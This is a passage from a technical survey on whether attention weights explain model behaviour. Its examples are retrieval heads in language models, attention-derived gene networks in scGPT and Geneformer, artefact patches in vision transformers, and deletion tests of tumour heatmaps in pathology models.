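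A high score shows only that attention and output coincide. To test whether the heads cause the answer, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads and, as a control, the same number of random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads had a much weaker effect. One model without its retrieval heads gave a fluent but wrong answer, recommending the Golden Gate Bridge. When only some of them were masked, its answer included the sandwich from the needle but left out the park, which suggests that different heads retrieve different parts of the needle.

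Masking the heads also lowered scores outside the needle test, by as much as 23.1 per cent on questions about news articles. It hurt performance on reasoning problems when the model wrote out its working, but not when the model answered directly, presumably because the direct answers relied on what it had memorised.

Later work has mostly confirmed that retrieval heads matter. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tested AI agents that receive records of earlier tasks in their prompts. Masking the top ten retrieval heads in one model, or the top five in another, removed much of the benefit of these records, while masking random heads had little effect. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a stricter control, which matches the random heads to the retrieval heads in number and layer and tests them on examples that were not used to select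 the heads.

### Limits of the retrieval label

The heads that retrieve a token from the context change from one step to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test separately at each step. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads passed at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads passed at least once. A fixed list of the top 20 heads therefore misses many of the heads that copy a particular token.

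Lin and colleagues ran the model once to find the heads copying at that step, masked them and ran the step again. Accuracy fell much further than when they masked the same number of heads from the fixed list. Other heads, including several from the list, began to copy instead, but not well enough to preserve the answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed list, because they chose the heads at each step by looking at the token the model was about to produce. It still shows that a list of retrieval heads describes an average. Wu and colleagues had partly recognised this when they found that only the strongest heads were active in every context.

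The copying criterion also limits the kinds of retrieval it can find. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) drops the requirement that the attended token match the output, and scores a head by its total attention from the question to the relevant document. *DySCO* (2026) uses the same score because strict copying overlooks retrieval by meaning. Both methods still select heads by attention alone.

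Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, included what a head writes in its score. In their example, the model must interpret a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower to answer "Yuki". A useful head may therefore attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write towards "Yuki". For each position, they calculated the head's direct contribution to the answer's score, in the same way as a name mover's contribution to the logit difference. They added up these contributions over the needle and subtracted the contribution from an equal length of other text. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with an average one, so that where it attended no longer depended on the question.

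The table shows the effect of ablating 50 heads in Qwen3-8B on questions whose answers the model can't simply copy. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer matches the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
| Copying score, on questions with literal answers | 0.292 |
| Copying score, on questions without literal answers | 0.337 |
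| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Contribution from the needle minus contribution elsewhere | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads never brought the score below 0.358, regardless of how many were ablated. The retrieval heads chosen by copying thus have only a modest effect on this kind of question. Much of the improvement came from scoring attention better, before Gema and colleagues took account of what the heads write. In two of the six models tested, the two scores that compare the needle with other text did about equally well, and in the largest Gemma model, the score based on attention alone did better. Including the OV circuit mainly made the choice of heads more reliable.

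Removing heads that write towards the answer directly lowers the answer's score, which could by itself explain the drop in performance. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated other heads that also contributed strongly to the answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal. Ablating the heads with the highest scores left the model's arithmetic and its recall of memorised facts intact, so the damage was specific to retrieval.

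The evidence is weaker for individual heads. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching as well as by contribution, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in a Gemma model. They therefore treat the heads they found as collectively important and don't claim that each one is essential.

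## Published cases in biology, medicine and vision

Biologists have used attention maps to draw conclusions about living cells as well as models. If a transformer trained on gene activity attends strongly from one gene to another, a researcher may conclude that one of them regulates the other. The researcher is then inferring first from the map to the model's computation, and then from the model to the cell. Gene regulation is a good test case because laboratories have switched off thousands of genes and recorded what changed.

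### How a cell becomes a list of tokens

A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA, and single-cell sequencing counts those copies for thousands of genes in each cell. scGPT is a transformer trained on about 33 million human cells, and Geneformer is one trained on about 30 million. Both treat a cell as a sentence and its genes as the words, but they represent the amount of RNA differently.

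In *scGPT*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave each gene its own token and added a vector for its expression level. They sorted the expressed genes in each cell into bins of equal size, so the top bin always holds that cell's most active genes, however many RNA copies the sequencer counted.

Geneformer, from *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology* (Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), takes each cell as a list of up to 2,048 genes, with no separate expression values. The list is ordered by each gene's expression relative to its typical level across the training data. A gene with 4 copies where 1 is typical comes before a gene with 50 copies where 100 is typical. This moves up many genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off and can be important at low levels.

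### From attention weights to a gene network

An attention map has a weight for every ordered pair of genes in a cell. A gene regulatory network consists of directed links from transcription factors to their targets, so the two are easy to equate. Cui and colleagues wrote that scGPT "implicitly encodes such relationships in its gene embeddings as well as attention maps".

They compared the maps of ordinary cells with those of cells in which experimenters had suppressed one transcription factor. *scPRINT*, the paper on a later model, describes the map as an average over cells and over all the heads in the last layer. They converted the weights to ranks and picked the 20 genes that the suppression seemed to influence most. For the transcription factor DDIT3, ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, listed all 20 genes as targets. For BHLHE40, it listed 19 of 20.

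These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many of 20 random genes would be listed, since a transcription factor can bind near thousands of genes. Binding near a gene also doesn't prove that the transcription factor regulates it.

Theodoris and colleagues wrote that Geneformer had encoded the hierarchy of gene networks in its attention weights. In cells from the lining of the aorta, 20 per cent of heads attended significantly more to transcription factors than to other genes. Some heads also favoured the central genes of a network involved in heart valve disease. But the same heads favoured the genes that came first in each cell's input list, and the input encoding moves transcription factors towards the front. A head that attends to the start of the list, whichever genes are there, could therefore produce part of this pattern.

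Theodoris and colleagues had better evidence that Geneformer learned something about gene networks. When they deleted the gene GATA4 from the input, the vectors of its direct targets changed more than those of its indirect targets. They also used the model to identify two genes whose removal might help diseased heart muscle, and removing either one in the laboratory made engineered heart tissue contract more strongly. These experiments support the model's predictions, but they don't show that attention weights describe regulation, because they changed the input and measured the output vectors. Later writers have often overlooked this distinction. *Foundation models in omics research*, a 2026 survey, suggests that Geneformer's attention patterns implicitly reconstruct regulatory networks, and *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, a review from the same year, presents the BHLHE40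 result as a case study.

### Predicting what a knockdown changes

In a February 2026 preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov compared the attention weights of an 18-layer version of Geneformer with gene knockdowns, experiments that reduce one gene's activity. The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (July 2026), has more controls and narrower conclusions.

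For each knockdown, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with the suppressed gene, averaged over heads and cells. Kendiukhov scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a gene whose expression changed ranks above one whose expression did not. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The table compares attention with the correlation between two genes' expression, and with statistics that describe one gene at a time. K562 is a leukaemia cell line and RPE1 is a retinal cell line.

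| Basis for the ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the ranked gene alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to the three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The other two statistics were a gene's average expression and how often sequencing failed to detect it. In K562, each of the three alone scored between 0.81 and 0.88.

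Ranking genes by variance gives the same order for every knockdown, so it can't contain information about which gene regulates which. It does well because genes with variable expression are more likely to show a detectable change, whichever gene the experimenter suppresses. Since this ranking beats attention, an AUROC of 0.7 is not evidence that the model has learned which genes regulate which, even though it is far above chance.

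Attention beat correlation by a clear margin in RPE1, across more than a thousand knockdowns. The advantage seems to come from the same single-gene properties. When Kendiukhov compared each affected gene only with unaffected genes that had similar statistics, attention scored 0.568 and correlation 0.561. In 77 K562 experiments that increased a gene's activity instead of reducing it, attention scored lower than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

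The preprint had no decisive check on whether the test could miss a real signal, and the journal article added one. Kendiukhov simulated cells with a known regulatory network, and adding information about pairs of genes raised the AUROC by about 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation gave all genes the same variance, so single-gene statistics carried little information. The result shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure would detect a small one when single-gene statistics already reach an AUROC of 0.9.

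### Known regulation in the attention maps

Predicting the effects of a knockdown is a different task from identifying direct regulation. A transcription factor may control a gene directly, yet suppressing the factor may change nothing because the cell compensates. Another gene may change a lot even though it is several steps downstream. The journal article therefore treats the two tasks separately.

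On the second task, Kendiukhov did find structure in attention when comparing it with TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets. Attention matched TRRUST best in late layers (AUROC up to 0.75), while early layers matched a database of interacting proteins better (0.64 in the first layer). For each of nine transcription factors with at least four known targets among the genes tested, attention in layer 13 ranked the targets above other genes more often than chance (mean AUROC 0.654). The result was much weaker in RPE1 cells, where the mean for 54 transcription factors was 0.559.

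It is unclear how much of this is specific to pairs of genes. The preprint's title says that attention captures co-expression, but 97 per cent of the match with TRRUST remained after Kendiukhov controlled for how similarly the two genes were expressed. In a different analysis, of K562, controlling for expression statistics removed about 76 per cent of the above-chance match, compared with 9 per cent for correlation. The properties of individual genes are therefore the likelier confound. In the journal article, Kendiukhov drops co-expression from the title and claims only that attention adds nothing to the prediction of knockdown effects.

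Kendiukhov also recommends grouping cells by state before extracting a network, because averaging over different kinds of cell can dilute a link found in only one of them. The article reports that this improved recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times in brain data. The gain for Geneformer's own attention maps was smaller, at most 0.06 in AUROC, and layer 13 showed none.

### Did the "regulatory" heads matter?

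To test whether heads that match known regulation have a special role, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each matched TRRUST, then set groups of heads to zero and remeasured the AUROC for K562 knockdowns.

| Heads set to zero | AUROC | p-value against the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| 5 highest-ranked | 0.704 | 0.24 |
| 20 highest-ranked | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| 50 highest-ranked | 0.701 | 0.10 |
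| 20 random | 0.697 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 lowest-ranked | 0.706 | 0.005 |

Making attention uniform in the ten highest-ranked heads had no effect either (0.703). Kendiukhov concludes in a blog post, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, that the heads most aligned with known regulation are the most dispensable for the model's computation.

That conclusion seems too strong. Removing 20 random heads had a significant effect, but it was only 0.007, and in an earlier version of the experiment two of three random sets had no significant effect. More importantly, the AUROC measures how well attention scores predict knockdowns, rather than measuring the model's own output. Removing the highest-ranked heads changed that output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov cites this to show that the ablations took effect, but it also suggests that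 these heads are important to the model.

The layer in which the attention was measured may explain part of the result. The baseline AUROC of 0.704 is exactly the score for layer 13. If Kendiukhov also measured attention in layer 13 after the ablations, removing anything later in the network could not have changed the score. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC at exactly 0.704, while removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. Heads that match TRRUST are probably concentrated in late layers, where the match is best, whereas random heads come from the whole network. Removing random heads would then lower the score more simply because more of them come before layer 13.

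Kendiukhov interprets the results as redundancy, meaning that many heads carry the relevant information. The results would look the same if the removed heads were irrelevant, and only removing the likely substitutes together could distinguish the two explanations. If the score mostly reflects properties of single genes, many heads could supply those properties without representing regulation.

The journal article's replication in scGPT is more informative because the ablations had a visible effect there. Kendiukhov removed 20 of the 96 heads and measured how well the remaining attention matched TRRUST. The score before removal was about 0.8.

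| Tissue | Loss without the 20 highest-ranked heads | Average loss without 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 |

The random sets varied by about 0.04 to 0.05, so none of these differences is reliable. This is reasonable evidence that regulatory information in scGPT is not concentrated in the highest-ranked heads, although an independent replication would be valuable.

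Other work has looked beyond attention. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) broke the residual streams of both models into features. Many of the features matched known biological pathways, but few responded specifically to gene perturbations. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used simulated cells because the true regulatory network is often unknown for real cells.

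### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. Its attention map, laid over the image, should show which parts the model used, and it often highlights the main object. But in several popular models the map has also shown isolated bright patches in places like a plain background.

Darcet and colleagues explained these bright patches in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). The patches had unusually long vectors at the model's output. As *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the findings, they tended to appear where neighbouring patches looked alike and so added little information. Their vectors were worse than others for reconstructing the patch itself, but better for classifying the whole image. The model seems to overwrite redundant patches with information about the whole image.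 This is another case of misleading labels, since the vector for a bright patch of sky may hold very little information about the sky.

To test this explanation, Darcet and colleagues gave the models somewhere else to put that information by adding registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. They trained three kinds of model with and without registers, and the maps had far fewer artefacts with them. This is good evidence that the artefacts come from a shortage of spare tokens, but it doesn't show that the cleaner map is a more faithful explanation. A heatmap laid over the image leaves out the registers, so it can look clean even if the model attends heavily to them.

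*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the long vectors to particular neurons and edited those neurons' activity in already trained models. Editing a trained model directly tests what produces the artefacts in that model, whereas retraining with registers produces a different model.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassesses the explanation in other architectures. It classes the longest 2 per cent of vectors in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers by that definition, so what matters is whether they behave differently from other tokens. The paper tests this by predicting a patch's position, its appearance and the class of the image.

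An artefact can still affect the output, as the broadcast sinks in image models do. But the picture's content at that spot does not explain the artefact's influence.

When a model that answers questions about images writes a word, its attention should fall on the part of the image that the word describes. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some unrelated image tokens also receive large attention weights because of their own properties, regardless of the word. Their vectors have very large values in the same few entries as the vector of the start token, the usual attention sink in language models. Researchers can check those entries to identify likely sinks, instead of judging by eye whether a bright patch on the attention map makes sense.

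### Tumour heatmaps tested by deletion

A digitised tissue slide is too large for most models to process whole, so pathology software cuts it into tiles. In a common design, an attention layer gives each tile a weight and a classifier takes the weighted sum as input, much as in the recurrent models that Jain and Wallace studied. Training labels often record only whether a slide contains a tumour, not where it is, so a heatmap of the weights is an attractive way to locate it.

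*DTFD-MIL* (2022) shows a weakness of these heatmaps. Its authors trained a model of this kind on CAMELYON-16, a collection of lymph node slides, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. In slides without a tumour, the attention heatmaps always had strong bright regions. Heatmaps of each tile's estimated probability of being cancerous mostly did not. Part of the reason is how researchers draw the maps. They rescale the weights within each slide:

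a′ = (a − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight)

The tile with the largest weight always gets the value 1, even on a healthy slide. An attention weight shows how much a tile counts towards the decision, so a tile with a large weight can be evidence against cancer.

Between them, two papers on a model called ResTopoMIL use heatmaps as evidence and run a deletion test. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed the heatmaps and confirmed that they were consistent with regions relevant to the tumour, which the paper presents as qualitative evidence. Agreement with experts makes a heatmap plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

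The later paper, *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026), removed the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tiles from CAMELYON-16 slides and ran the model again. As a control, it removed the same number of tiles at random.

| Tiles removed | AUROC for detecting slides with a tumour |
|---|---|
| None | 0.973 |
| 10 per cent, at random | 0.961 |
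| 10 per cent, highest-scoring | 0.835 |

The loss was more than ten times as large for the highest-scoring tiles (0.138 against 0.012), so the model's answers clearly depended on them. But the scores for ResTopoMIL were each tile's direct contribution to the class score, not attention weights. That contribution includes what the tile adds as well as how much it counts, so the result supports that kind of heatmap but provides little evidence about attention weights.

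The random control is also fairly easy to beat. If the tumour covers a small part of a slide, removing random tiles usually leaves most of it in place, while removing the tiles picked by any method that finds tumours will take it out. Removing the tiles inside a pathologist's outline might have hurt the model's performance as much as removing the tiles it scored highest. A stricter control would remove the same number of tumour tiles, chosen without using the scores.

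Deletion can also have almost no effect. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) ran a similar test on lung cancer slides and measured the change in the probability of the right class. Deleting the 256 highest-ranked tiles lowered that probability by 0.001 for TransMIL, a widely used transformer, and by 0.090 for another model, MHIM-MIL. TransMIL's ranking may be poor, or the slides may contain so many informative tiles that losing 256 barely changes the prediction.

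Adding tiles back can help to decide between these explanations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, tests explanation methods that include last-layer attention and attention rollout by removing the most important patches from the full image in order, and separately by restoring them to an empty one. If a slide contains many informative tiles, restoring the first few tiles in a good ranking should bring back the model's confidence, even though deleting those same tiles changes nothing.
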